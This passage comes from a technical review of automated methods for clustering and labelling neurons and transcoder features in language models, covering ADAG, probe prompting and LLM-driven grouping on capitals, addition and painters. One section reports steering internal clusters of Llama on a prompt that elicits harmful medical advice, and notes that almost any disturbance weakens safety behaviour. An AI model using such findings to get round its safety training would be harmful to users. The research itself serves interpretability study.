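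To see how common such distant causes are, the researchers took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found the web texts that activated each one most. The eight preceding tokens accounted for most of a neuron's input profile only in the first three layers. To study effects, they then looked for the neuron in each layer that contributed most to the correct next token. In the first layer, this neuron was at an earlier token position more than half the time.

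This is good evidence that activation examples leave out relevant causes, but ADAG's input profiles are also incomplete. In later layers, most of the attribution goes to a special marker at the start of the text. Arora and colleagues exclude this marker because they believe attention falls on it by default, so the profile of a typical late neuron covers less than half of its total attribution.

### The similarity score

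For each prompt, ADAG computes the cosine similarity between two neurons' input profiles, $a$, and between their output profiles, $b$. It sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean:

$$s=\frac{2\,a^+b^+}{a^++b^+},\qquad a^+=\max(0,a),\quad b^+=\max(0,b)$$

Suppose "Dallas" drives two neurons, but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, so their causes are similar ($a=0.9$) and their effects are opposed ($b=-0.8$). The score is 0, while the plain mean is 0.05. If instead $a=0.9$ and $b=0.1$, the harmonic mean is 0.18 and the plain mean is 0.5. Two neurons therefore need both similar causes and similar effects to get a high score.

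ADAG averages these scores over the prompts in which both neurons belong to the circuit, and a pair that never occurs together gets 0. A pair that scores 0.9 on its only shared prompt therefore ranks above a pair that scores 0.8 on all 50 prompts, although the evidence for the second pair is much better.

The sign of the activation can cause another problem. A Llama neuron can have a strongly negative activation, and its input profile then sums to a negative number. Under the formula, two neurons with the same causes but activations of opposite sign would have an input similarity near −1 and a score of 0, even if both promoted the same answer. The hand-made group "say a capital" contains such a mix, with three neurons that matter when negative and one when positive. The paper's text describes the input profile as proportions of the activation. Dividing by the activation would remove the problem,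 but the printed formula omits this step.

ADAG then runs spectral clustering on the average scores, with a number of clusters that the researchers choose by hand.

### How often clusters mix opposites

For their comparison of nine clustering methods, Arora and colleagues used neurons from 50 questions about state capitals. They measured balance by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean, which is 0 if all clusters are equally large. They also counted the pairs of neurons within a cluster that had opposite effects on every candidate token. In this table, the first number in each cell is for 16 clusters and the second for 64:

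| Method | Opposing pairs | Silhouette | Variation in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG (harmonic mean, normalised) | 0.1%, 0.0% | 0.07, 0.19 | 0.34, 0.39 |
| Plain mean with negatives set to zero, normalised | 1.3%, 0.5% | −0.10, 0.14 | 0.25, 0.40 |
| Harmonic mean, not normalised | 1.3%, 11.7% | 0.09, 0.20 | 1.91, 3.05 |
| Plain mean with negatives set to zero, not normalised | 0.5%, 5.2% | 0.09, 0.27 | 1.79, 2.04 |
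| K-means | 14.4%, 10.3% | −0.06, 0.02 | 2.97, 4.16 |
| Ward | 14.6%, 12.4% | −0.08, −0.05 | 3.28, 5.18 |
| Spectral clustering on joined profiles | 20.2%, 22.5% | −0.17, −0.18 | 3.81, 7.12 |

The last three methods join each neuron's profiles into one long vector, and they do badly on every measure. Their clusters are extremely uneven in size. With 64 clusters, the variation would be 5.18 if one cluster held about two thirds of the neurons and the others shared the rest equally. A cluster that large will contain many opposing pairs whatever the clustering criterion, so the share of opposing pairs again partly measures imbalance.

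The harmonic mean only partly explains ADAG's result. "Normalised" in the table refers to the graph Laplacian, which in this version adjusts for each neuron's total similarity to all the others. The harmonic mean without this adjustment still leaves 11.7% opposing pairs at 64 clusters, while the plain mean with it leaves only 0.5%. ADAG's score was also designed to separate opposites, which makes a low count less impressive. The count is also strict, since it excludes pairs that disagree on four of the five candidates.

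ADAG's silhouette scores are low, averaging 0.07 at 16 clusters and 0.19 at 64. The highest silhouette score in the comparison, 0.27, comes from a method whose clusters contain 5.2% opposing pairs. ADAG's clusters may be useful for summarising a circuit, but these scores give little reason to think that the neurons fall into distinct groups.

### Human and model labels

ADAG describes a cluster's inputs and outputs separately. For the inputs, it averages the members' input profiles and highlights the most influential words in each prompt, and a fine-tuned Llama model writes descriptions from these. For the outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 writes descriptions from the candidate tokens and their average contributions, scaled to between −10 and 10. The pipeline scores each set of descriptions with a simulator and keeps the one with the highest correlation. Claude Opus 4.6 then combines the two chosen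 descriptions into a label of one to three words. If a cluster suppresses something, the label has the form "not[southern capitals]".

Arora and colleagues tested the descriptions on eight groups of neurons that people had selected by hand for the Dallas question. An expert wrote descriptions from the same evidence that the language models received. These are the correlations:

| Group | Inputs, model | Inputs, human | Outputs, model | Outputs, human |
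|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.941 | 0.784 | 0.946 | 0.610 |
| Texas | 0.871 | 0.925 | 0.997 | 0.951 |
| Capital | 0.928 | 0.907 | 0.828 | 0.792 |
| Location | 0.771 | 0.618 | 0.739 | 0.579 |
| Say Austin | 0.437 | 0.665 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Say a capital | 0.797 | 0.853 | 0.727 | 0.518 |
| Say a location | 0.465 | 0.545 | 0.846 | 0.656 |
| State | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.810 | 0.477 |
| Mean | 0.774 | 0.779 | 0.812 | 0.648 |

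For inputs, the human expert and the model each won four times. For outputs, the model won seven times and tied once. But the comparison is biased towards the model. Its result is the best of 20 descriptions, chosen by the same score that the table reports, and in a separate test, increasing the number of attempts from 5 to 20 raised scores substantially. Claude Haiku also acted as the simulator for outputs, so it may predict better from descriptions in its own style. The result shows that the model's descriptions are useful to a language model, but people might still find the expert's clearer.

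Hand-made groups are also easier to describe than the clusters ADAG finds. Some input descriptions for its 64 clusters are garbled. The one for the Dallas and Texas cluster gives "hard drinks" as an example of a location, and another begins with the meaningless word "mustacheardownloader". The output descriptions are more coherent, but the paper does not report scores for either kind of description on these clusters.

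The short labels also differ between two tables in the appendix. Cluster 0 is "western state capitals" in one and "Montana capitals" in the other, and cluster 36 is "Los Angeles California" in one and "state tokens" in the other. The second difference would matter to anyone using the label to predict what the cluster does, because one label names a single city and the other covers state names in general.

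### Removing clusters on capitals and addition

Steering is a stronger test of a label because it changes the neurons and measures the effect on the output. On the Dallas question, Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting the cluster "capital city first token" to zero made "Texas" the top answer at 93.4%, as expected if the model could still identify the state but not name its capital. Removing "Dallas Texas" reduced "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Both results fit the labels well, but 21 of the 25 clusters tested on this question changed the probability of "Austin" by less than two percentage points.

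Removing the "not[southern capitals]" cluster caused one of the small changes, raising the probability of "Austin" to 98.4%. Arora and colleagues cite this as a match between label and effect, but the two didn't match on a question about Georgia. Most ablations with little effect left "Atlanta" at about 34%, while removing this cluster lowered it to 26.6% and raised the probability of "Georgia". Atlanta is a southern capital, so from the label we would expect its probability to rise. The cluster's longer description would fit both results because it includes suppressing state names as well as capitals, but the short label omits state names.

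The pipeline also worked on a larger model, Qwen3 32B, where removing either of two clusters, "Austin Dallas capital" or "Sacramento S-capitals", nearly eliminated the correct answer to the Dallas question. Removing the second reduced "Austin" from almost 100% to 1%. The paper calls this second cluster a broad supernode for capitals, which is a better name than the automatic label because a reader looking for the neurons that produce "Austin" would have no reason to pick a cluster named after Sacramento.

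For addition, Arora and colleagues traced all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and divided the neurons into 256 clusters. They plotted each cluster's contribution for every pair of numbers, so the labels can be checked directly against the plots. The cluster labelled "Sums near 42" was active mainly when the sum was close to 40 or 140, so its label describes only half of the pattern. The cluster labelled "Correct even operand sums" was active when the sum was even.

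They then steered the clusters in the circuit for 18 + 24, but the top answer stayed 42 each time. The changes in probability support some labels more than others. Removing the cluster labelled "correct even operand sums" raised the probabilities of 41 and 43 from close to zero to 2.8% and 1.5%, which fits a cluster that favours even answers. Removing "sums near 42" left the probability of 42 at 93.8%, about the same as most other ablations. But removing "first operand 86" lowered it to 81.6%, although the problem contains no 86.

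The model may add numbers by combining many weak rules, so that the others compensate when one is missing. Testing this would require removing several clusters together, but the appendix reports only removals of single clusters. In the companion paper, Arora and colleagues also found that single neurons can distinguish sums by their last digit, so part of the structure of the model's addition is visible without clustering if someone already knows to look for last digits.

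### Labels and steering on medical advice

The most useful test of the labels is an experiment on harmful medical advice. It uses a prompt that sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to recommend taking pills without checking what they are, and 150 variants that succeed to different degrees. Arora and colleagues traced the model's circuits on the variants, just before its reply begins, and sorted the neurons into 20 clusters. They then set each cluster to zero, or doubled it, on the original prompt and generated 50 replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the replies were harmful.

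Without steering, 28% of replies were harmful. The team that discovered the prompt had reported only 5.5%, but used a different judge, so comparisons between clusters mean more than the absolute rates. The correlations in this table are between a cluster's contribution and the rate of harmful replies across the variants:

| Label | Neurons | Correlation | Harmful when removed | Harmful when doubled |
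|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |
| Safety refusal trigger | 22 | +0.56 | 28% | 66% |
| Cautious medication hedging | 25 | −0.29 | 54% | 26% |

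Removing the 13 neurons in the "pills safety redirect" cluster had the effect its label suggests. It raised the rate of harmful replies from 28% to 88%, although it also raised the rate of incoherent replies from 5% to 21%. Removing "medication safety deflection", whose label means almost the same thing, had the opposite effect and left no harmful replies. For two other clusters, the effect was also the opposite of what the label suggests. Removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled the rate of harmful replies, and doubling "safety refusal trigger" raised it to 66%. Each rate has a standard error of up to six percentage points, so these reversals are unlikely to be due to chance.

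Nine of the 20 labels refer to safety, caution, refusals or disclaimers. If these labels are accurate, removing their clusters should make harmful replies more common, and doubling the clusters should make such replies less common. Removal raised the rate of harmful replies for seven of the nine, but also for six of the other 11 clusters. Doubling lowered the rate for only two of the nine, both by amounts that could be chance. It raised the rate for 17 of the 20 clusters, so disturbing the model in almost any way may weaken its safety training. Steering random groups of neurons of the same sizes would show how much of each effect is specific to the cluster, but the paper does not include this control.

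The labels may fail because the output profiles cover only the candidates for the first token of the reply. A cluster could promote an opening typical of cautious replies but affect the advice that follows differently. The correlations do not reveal this either. The "Medication safety deflection" cluster contributed more on variants with fewer harmful replies, which fits its label, but removing it eliminated harmful replies.

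Another possibility is that removing the cluster stopped the model from answering the question. The judge checked only whether a reply was unsafe and whether it was coherent, so a fluent reply about something else would count as safe. Removing cluster 16 also left no harmful replies, and Arora and colleagues suspect something similar there. They say the cluster seems to be responsible for following instructions in general. The paper calls it "urgent medication reminders" in the results table and "medical pronouns" in the text, and neither name refers to following instructions.

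## Testing groups by swapping them: probe prompting

ADAG's medical experiment had no random control. Label scores cannot replace one, because labels can score well even if the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. They had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each autoencoder, then scored the labels by fuzzing.

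In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but in the smallest models the random versions did worse. When Heap and colleagues ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's input vector, the scores were close to chance. The researchers leave the mechanism open, but this result suggests that random models can score well because their input vectors still identify the tokens. Even in a random network, "Texas" always enters as the same vector, and random weights can preserve the differences between tokens. An autoencoder can therefore learn a feature for "Texas", which is easy to label. Consistent with this, features of the random models tended to fire on one or a few distinct tokens, while those of the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

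Heap and colleagues claim that average label scores can fail to show that autoencoders learn more from trained models than from random ones. They do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing more. A causal test would show the difference, since a random network cannot output the capital of Texas and no group of its features could make it do so.

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) groups features of a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B and tests the groups causally, with controls. *Circuit Tracing* used the same kind of transcoder, in which a feature can contribute to the outputs of several MLP layers. Fixed rules form and name the groups instead of a clustering algorithm, and the language model only writes short test sentences.

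### Probe prompts and four roles

The pipeline starts with the attribution graph of a seed prompt, such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A language model picks out the main concepts in the prompt and writes four or five similarly worded probe prompts about them. Two of the probes for Dallas are "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas" and "The capital city of Texas is Austin".

The pipeline then records each feature's activations on the probes. It notes the token where the feature peaks, how many tokens activate it, and how its response compares with its response to the seed prompt. From these it computes a few summary numbers, such as how often the feature peaks on the same token and how many different tokens it peaks on. The rules apply thresholds to these numbers to give each feature one of four roles:

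| Role | Typical response to the probes | Example of a name |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Peaks on the same content word each time | Texas |
| Concept | Peaks on several related content words | Hopper, for a feature that fires on "Edward", "Hopper" and "painting" |
| Relationship | Fires across much of the sentence, with no clear peak | (capital) related |
| Say X | Peaks on function words near a content word, in the later half of the network | Say (Austin) |

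Features with the same role and name form a supernode. For the "say X" role, the rules search up to seven tokens from the function word for the content word that the feature might promote. They search forwards from "is" and backwards from "of".

One feature shows why a single prompt is not enough. On the Dallas prompt it fires only on the final "is", so it looks like a detector for that word. On the probes it also fires on "as" and "the", and its highest activation, about 63, is on "the" just before "capital city", so its label under the rules is "Say (capital)".

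In Birardi and Paulo's figure, the feature reaches 26 on the "is" before "Austin" and 21 on the "the" before "seat of government". This contradicts their statement that the function words where it peaks all come immediately before "capital". The feature may promote words connected with capitals more generally.

The names come from the words in the probes, so the pipeline can't name a function that the probes leave out. It also depends on a list of function words. Birardi and Paulo got incoherent groups from a French prompt until they added French words to the English list.

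### Completeness and replacement in the Dallas graph

The Dallas graph has 1,182 features, and the rules put 458 of them into eight groups: capital, state, Texas, Dallas, Austin, Say (capital), Say (Texas) and Say (Austin). In a public version of the graph on Neuronpedia, a person sorted 21 features (22 according to the paper's appendix) into five groups.

Two scores measure how much of the graph the grouped features cover. Completeness is the share of the influence on the subgraph's nodes that comes from grouped features, with more weight for nodes that matter more to the output. Replacement is the share of the influence from the input tokens to the output that passes only through grouped features. If an answer depends on a chain of three steps, and 80% of the influence at each step comes from grouped features, completeness is 0.8 but replacement is only $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$.

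The automatic groups score 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement, against 0.70 and 0.30 for the human ones. But the automatic groups contain more than twenty times as many features, so higher scores are expected. The scores depend on which features are included, not on how they are grouped. An earlier version of the paper divided the same 39 features in three ways and got nearly identical scores. Sorting the 458 features at random would not change the scores much.

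### Swapping one state for another

The swap test checks whether the groups' labels match what the groups do. For example, the model should answer "Sacramento" to a certain prompt about Oakland. If the labels are accurate, suppressing the groups for California and Sacramento while amplifying those for Texas and Austin should change the answer to "Austin".

To change a feature, the pipeline multiplies its original activation by a strength $M$, scales the feature's decoder vectors by the result, and adds them to the model's activations. The strength is 20 for target features and −2 for source features, which should reverse the source features' contribution rather than just remove it. If the swap fails, the pipeline tries seven strengths from 0.1 to 20, then up to six more near the point where the output starts to change sharply.

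The pipeline also tries swapping the city, state, and capital groups individually, in pairs, and all together. A swap counts as a success if any of these seven combinations works. The criterion for working is also fairly loose, since the target answer can appear anywhere in the ten generated tokens.

Only the Dallas graph has human groups, so Birardi and Paulo used it as the target and the other 49 states as sources. The source features came from the automatic groups in every condition, and only the target features varied:

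| Target features | Average number amplified | States redirected to "Austin", out of 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 96.5 | 40 |
| Human groups | 4.0 | 38 |
| Human groups with shuffled names | 3.4 | 0 |
| 10 features with the most influence | 10 | 3 |
| 21 features with the most influence | 21 | 3 |
| 100 features with the most influence | 100 | 6 |
| 200 features with the most influence | 200 | 1 |

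The paper's main text describes the control that scored 0 as random, but according to the appendix, this control used the human-selected features with their names shuffled.

The automatic groups did about as well as the human ones but used 24 times as many features per swap. A successful swap doesn't show that every feature in a group is needed, so many of the 96.5 features may have added nothing. But some swaps do seem to need many features. In a separate test with Facebook as the target, amplifying the 1, 3, 5 or 10 most influential features never produced "Mark Zuckerberg", while amplifying all 67 did.

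High influence alone does not explain the result. The top 100 features were about as numerous as the features in the automatic groups and had more than twice their total influence, but amplifying them redirected only six states. These controls were tested with the same search for a strength, but not with the seven combinations, because all their features were amplified together.

That difference matters a lot. In an earlier run, when Birardi and Paulo used the automatic names to divide the high-influence features into combinations, the top 200 redirected 82% of the states instead of 2%. Either the names identify the right features to amplify, or seven attempts are much better than one. The control with shuffled names supports the first explanation, since it never succeeded even with all seven combinations. But its features had less than a third of the influence of those in the human groups.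 A better control would divide the top 100 features into three random sets and try all seven combinations.

### Capitals, authors, founders and painters

Birardi and Paulo then ran swaps in both directions between all 50 states, and between items in three other domains. The tasks in those domains were to name the author of a book with a given character, the founder of the company that makes a given product, and the first name of a painter.

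They compared the automatic groups with two controls. The first used random features from outside the named groups, with the same number in each layer as the groups, much as Hod and colleagues did for image classifiers. They drew three random sets for each pair and kept the best. The second used the most influential features, added until their total influence matched that of the groups. They searched for a strength for both controls but did not try the seven combinations.

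| Domain | Pairs | All three groups, strength 20 | Best combination, with search | Random features, with search | Matched influence, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 31.4% | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors | 90 | 6.7% | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders | 132 | 23.5% | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters | 90 | 4.4% | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

Much of the success comes from choosing the best combination for each pair. For capitals, the best single combination (state and capital) worked for 43.6% of pairs. Choosing the best of the seven combinations for each pair raised this to 69.8%, and the strength search added only three more percentage points.

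The fairest comparison with random features is therefore the one without any selection. When the researchers swapped all three groups at strength 20, the success rates in the four domains were 31.4%, 6.7%, 23.5% and 4.4%, compared with 4.6%, 0%, 0.5% and 0% for single random sets. The named groups' advantage is smaller than in the headline figures, but it holds in every domain.

The figures for random capitals contain an error. A single random set succeeded in 4.6% of cases, so the best of three sets cannot succeed in only 0.7%. If 4.6% is right, the best of three could reach at most about 14% before the strength search, which is still far below 72.8%.

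The column for matched influence agrees with the detailed results in the appendix, but two of its rows do not cover the same pairs as the rest of the table. For painters, the control covered only 56 pairs. On those pairs the groups succeeded 16.1% of the time and the control 7.1%, a difference that could easily be chance ($p=0.23$). For founders, the appendix lists 132 pairs, but its 44 wins for the groups and its 48.9-point lead fit 90 pairs. The groups' success rate there is 50.0%, not the 41.7% in the main table. The large differences for capitals and authors do not have this problem.

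Painters may be difficult because the answer is a first name such as "Claude", which has many meanings unrelated to painting. The graphs for painters also leave more of the model's computation unexplained. Even some of the successes are doubtful. The paper calls the swap from a Seurat painting to Monet's *Water Lilies* a success in name only, because the probability of "Claude" peaked at about 6% and "Georges" remained the stronger answer.

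### Groups that remove an answer without replacing it

Random features removed the original answer about as often as the named groups did. With all three groups at strength 20, the named groups removed the source capital in 92.8% of cases and random features removed it in 83.4%. In the other three domains, random features removed the original answer more often than the named groups did. A test that checked only whether the original answer disappeared would have made random features look meaningful. ADAG's steering results therefore call for caution, because some of them depend on a correct answer becoming less likely after a cluster is removed.

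Producing a chosen answer is harder, and the failures can show when a group's name is wrong or too broad. In a swap from Vermont to Kansas, the model named the Kansas city of Hutchinson instead of the capital, Topeka. Birardi and Paulo suggest that the features in the Kansas group represent Kansas cities in general. In a swap from Windows to Oculus, the model said "Rift", an Oculus product, instead of the founder's name. The Oculus groups seem to represent the company's products.

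The city groups also differed from the others. Adding them to the state and capital groups reduced the success rate for capitals from 43.6% to 31.5%. The effect was much stronger for authors. Swapping the book and author groups worked for 66.7% of pairs, but adding the character groups reduced this to 5.6%. Birardi and Paulo attribute this to these features representing the model's input rather than the output it should produce. This fits the features' names, but the extra features could also disrupt the model more.

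Like ADAG's labels, the names are based on one kind of prompt, so a group may have other functions even if a swap succeeds. Amplification can also push features well beyond their normal range. The default strength of 20 is far above the doubling that Patel and colleagues used on similar questions, although many swaps succeeded at much lower strengths, with a median of about 4 for the automatic Dallas groups. The swaps therefore show that the features can produce an answer when amplified, but not that the model normally relies on them to produce it.

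Some features also change names from one graph to another. Many of these changes make sense, such as "Say (Austin)" becoming "Say (Sacramento)" in the California graph. But 7% of the features shared between graphs for state capitals had unrelated names in the two graphs, as did 40% of those shared between graphs for authors. Birardi and Paulo suspect that the way they match literary names causes many of the mismatches.

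### Rules as an alternative to clusters

With fixed rules, a researcher can trace every assignment to a threshold and adjust that threshold, which isn't possible with clusters from k-means or spectral clustering. But fixed rules also require choosing the possible roles in advance. Birardi and Paulo based their four roles on earlier case studies, so a feature with a new kind of role would either get one of the four anyway or remain ungrouped.

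To see whether the roles match natural groups, they clustered about 8,000 features from all four domains, using six numbers to summarise each feature's responses. All three methods pointed to more than four clusters. HDBSCAN found 13, Ward's silhouette score levelled off at 8, and a statistical model of overlapping clusters fitted best with about 10. The dictionary role, in particular, seemed to contain two kinds of feature. Some fire on a single word, while others have a peak that moves between words and get the role through a fallback rule.

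The four roles are still not arbitrary. Moving any of the main thresholds by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features. Grouping the features into four clusters with k-means gave an adjusted Rand index of 0.51 with the roles, well above chance. Within single domains, the index ranged from 0.24 for painters to 0.60 for founders. Some agreement is expected because the rules and the clustering used the same summaries. Using more clusters would not replace the names, because the summaries describe how a feature responds rather than which concept it responds to, so features for Texas and Dallas could look identical.

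The earlier version of the paper compared rules with clusters more directly, on a graph for a prompt about Michael Jordan. Features that the rules grouped together had much more similar activations than features clustered by cosine similarity, 0.76 against 0.13. They also peaked on the same token more often, but this is partly circular because the rules use peak tokens to name the groups. The silhouette score gave a different ranking:

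| Grouping of the same 39 features | Similarity of activations | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.13 | −0.39 |
| Neighbouring layers | 0.42 | 0.71 |

Grouping features by layer had by far the best silhouette score, although features in neighbouring layers can do unrelated things. That version had no causal tests. The swap test would work for any grouping, but Birardi and Paulo compared their groups only with human groups and with controls that ignore or shuffle the names, so it is unknown whether learned clusters, such as ADAG's, would redirect the model's answers as often as the rule-based groups.

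## Letting the language model do the grouping

Birardi and Paulo's rules form groups from the features' activations and then name the groups. A pipeline can instead have a language model describe each unit first and then group the descriptions. This works for any unit that a language model can describe, and a reader can see from the descriptions why two units ended up together. But a unit with a wrong description is likely to end up in the wrong group.

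### Clusters of descriptions

In 2023, Bills and colleagues used an embedding model to turn each of their explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons into a vector, placing texts with similar meanings close together. They then clustered the vectors and had GPT-4 write a label for each cluster. Two neurons could therefore share a cluster even if they never fired on the same text.

Most of these explanations were poor, so the clusters are hard to trust. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether a neuron fired on all the texts that referred to the concept in its explanation, and on no others. It also tested whether the neuron had the causal role that the explanation implied. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates and almost no causal support. A cluster called "names of months" could therefore consist of neurons whose explanations all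 mention months but are mostly wrong.

The researcher also has to decide how similar two descriptions must be before they count as one concept. *Signal in the Noise* (2025) uses bottom-up clustering to merge autoencoder features whose descriptions are related, partly to count how many distinct concepts a neuron carries. It repeats the clustering with similarity cutoffs of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15 to check whether its results depend on the cutoff.

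Descriptions have improved since 2023. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released descriptions of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters wrote them, and on automated metrics they were about as good as a human expert's. Transluce, the team's non-profit research lab, used the descriptions in an interface called Monitor, which groups active neurons by their descriptions to draw attention to concepts a user might not expect.

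Steinhardt's 2024 talk *Scalably Understanding AI with AI* gives the example of language models that say 9.8 is smaller than 9.11. Monitor showed a cluster of date-related neurons that were active on "9.11". The models may be reading the numbers as dates, since 8 September comes before 11 September. The cluster alone doesn't show that these neurons cause the wrong answer, but users can test the idea by using the descriptions to find the neurons and then steering them.

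### Three phases

Patel and colleagues skip the embeddings and have GPT-5 mini write the descriptions and sort them into groups. They group the units in the attribution graph of a single prompt, which are mainly transcoder features of Gemma 2 2B.

For each feature, GPT-5 mini receives five texts on which the feature fires strongly, and the tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses. It writes a label of up to five words and a short elaboration. For the Dallas question, it labelled one feature "Texas (state)". It labelled another "capital (economics)" because that feature's texts were about loans and investment. It labelled a third, which fires on prepositions and articles before place names, "say capital city".

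The grouping then has three phases:

1. GPT-5 mini receives the descriptions of the 50 most influential features and sorts them into named groups.
2. It receives the remaining features in batches of 50. It can add each one to an existing group or leave it ungrouped, and in rare cases it can start a new group.
3. It reviews the result, merges equivalent groups, drops irrelevant ones and moves misplaced features.

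In every phase, it also sees the original prompt and Gemma's three most likely next tokens.

Like HDBSCAN, the pipeline can leave units out, but GPT-5 mini leaves out features that seem irrelevant to the prompt rather than those with no close neighbours. Its instructions for borderline cases are inconsistent. They tell it to put weak or isolated features in "Ungrouped", adding that this is not a failure, but also to prefer a plausible existing group for borderline features.

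The pipeline is cheap compared with annotating by hand. It costs about 5 cents to process a graph with 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with about 585.

### Comparison with human groups

Patel and colleagues compared the pipeline with human annotations of 15 graphs. Three of the graphs are about Michael Jordan's sport, in English, French and Spanish, so the set covers fewer than 15 topics.

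For each group, a language model combined the members' descriptions into a single group description. In the feature detection test, a scorer saw this description and ten feature descriptions, and had to pick the one that belonged to the group. In the text detection test, the scorer had to pick the five texts out of ten that activated the group's features.

| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection | Features per group |
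|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| Pipeline, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| Pipeline, 200 most influential features | 81.9% | 81.7% | 11.6 |
| Pipeline, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | not given |
| Chance | 10% | 50% | |

With groups of similar size, the pipeline scores 14 points higher than human annotators on feature detection but does no better on text detection. Feature detection favours the pipeline because it tests how well descriptions match groups, and the pipeline built its groups by matching descriptions. Human annotators can also consider where a feature is in the graph and what it connects to. If they grouped two features with the same role but different descriptions, this would lower their score.

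The group description is based partly on the description of the feature that the scorer has to find, which may be why even random groups score more than twice the chance level. Text detection is a fairer test because the scorer has to recognise texts instead of descriptions. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the scorer, the human groups scored slightly higher on text detection than the full pipeline (72.0% against 70.9%).

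Both tests take their wrong options from ungrouped features in the same graph, which may also favour the full pipeline. People grouped about 34 features per graph and left around 550 ungrouped, some of which would probably fit one of their groups. If 30 of the 550 fit a group as well as its own members do, at least one of the nine wrong options would fit in about 40% of questions. A scorer that recognised every fitting description but had to guess among them would then be right only 79% of the time.

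If the pipeline sorts all the features, few that fit a group should be left among the wrong options. This could explain why feature detection rises from 81.9% with 200 features to 93.4% with all of them. It is probably not the whole explanation, because text detection takes its wrong options from the same features but rises by only 1.5 points.

### Finding the intermediate step

Patel and colleagues also ran the pipeline on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half about US states and half about countries. For 97 of them, it produced a group for the state or country that links the city to the capital. Of the graphs for the other three questions, two contained a suitable feature that the pipeline had not grouped, and one contained no suitable feature.

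This is a good result, but GPT-5 mini had more than the feature descriptions to work from. It can link Dallas to Texas without them, and its prompt includes the question and an instruction to preserve intermediate steps. The prompt also requires group names to come from the feature descriptions, which limits how much the model can add from its own knowledge. One could test how much it adds by giving it the features from the Dallas graph with a question about Oakland and checking whether it reports a group for California.

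Steering experiments support the groups. Setting a state or country group to zero made the correct answer less likely, and doubling it made the correct answer more likely, even on questions the model had first got wrong. The drop is weak evidence, since Birardi and Paulo found that disturbing random features also removes correct answers. Random changes are less likely to produce the increase, although there was no random control to test this.

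The pipeline is also cheap enough to use for finding graphs worth studying. Patel and colleagues ran it on 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, which would cost about 50 dollars at 5 cents per graph. GPT-5.4 rated the resulting graphs for qualities such as hidden intermediate concepts. The researchers used these ratings to select ten graphs, examined them by hand, and found two interesting.

One of the two was for the text "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continued with "Fork". The graph contained several groups for rivers, although the text doesn't mention water. Gemma went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River", so the researchers suggest that it was planning ahead. But "North Fork" is a common name for a branch of a river, so the river features may just have helped to predict "Fork". The paper reports no steering experiment that would distinguish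 these explanations.

### Coherent groups without the arithmetic

The pipeline did much worse on addition. Earlier research found that a language model can add numbers along two parallel pathways, one for the exact sum of single digits and one for the rough size of the result. Patel and colleagues ran the pipeline on about 200 additions of two- and three-digit numbers to see whether its groups would show these pathways. A language model then sorted the names of all 1,885 groups:

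| What the name refers to | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the problem, such as a digit or the plus sign | 1,228 | 65% |
| Producing a number | 542 | 29% |
| A mechanism of addition | 12 | 1% |
| Something else | 103 | 5% |

The graph for 114 + 405, for example, had groups for particular digits and the plus sign, but none for carrying or estimating the size of the sum. Other groups had vague or irrelevant names, such as "year digits" and "digits and currency".

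These groups still scored well. On 20 of the arithmetic graphs, feature detection was 87% and text detection was 70%. The feature detection score is higher than the 66.6% for groups made by humans on the 15 reference graphs. Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores measure whether a group is internally coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure. If every feature in a group fires on the digit 4, the label "digit 4" is accurate and a scorer can easily find the members, whether or not the model can add.

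The problem probably starts with the descriptions. A feature that helps to add numbers may also fire on years and prices in ordinary text, so five such examples could easily lead to the label "year digits". If the description doesn't mention addition, the grouping step can't recover that role. ADAG traced its neurons on the sums themselves, and its clusters showed patterns such as a preference for even results. Patel and colleagues think that better descriptions and grouping instructions might still make their approach work for arithmetic.

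The count of 12 may make the grouping look worse than it was, because it is based only on the groups' names. A group called "digit 5" could be mislabelled but still contain the right features for some step of the addition.

It is also unclear how much of the known structure these graphs should contain. The paper does not separately check that Gemma 2 2B uses both pathways. In its two examples, the graphs explain only the first digit of the answer, such as the 5 in 519 for 114 + 405. The exact sum of the last digits matters for that digit only if a carry reaches it, so the pathway for exact sums might have little influence in such a graph.

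### Same topic, different functions

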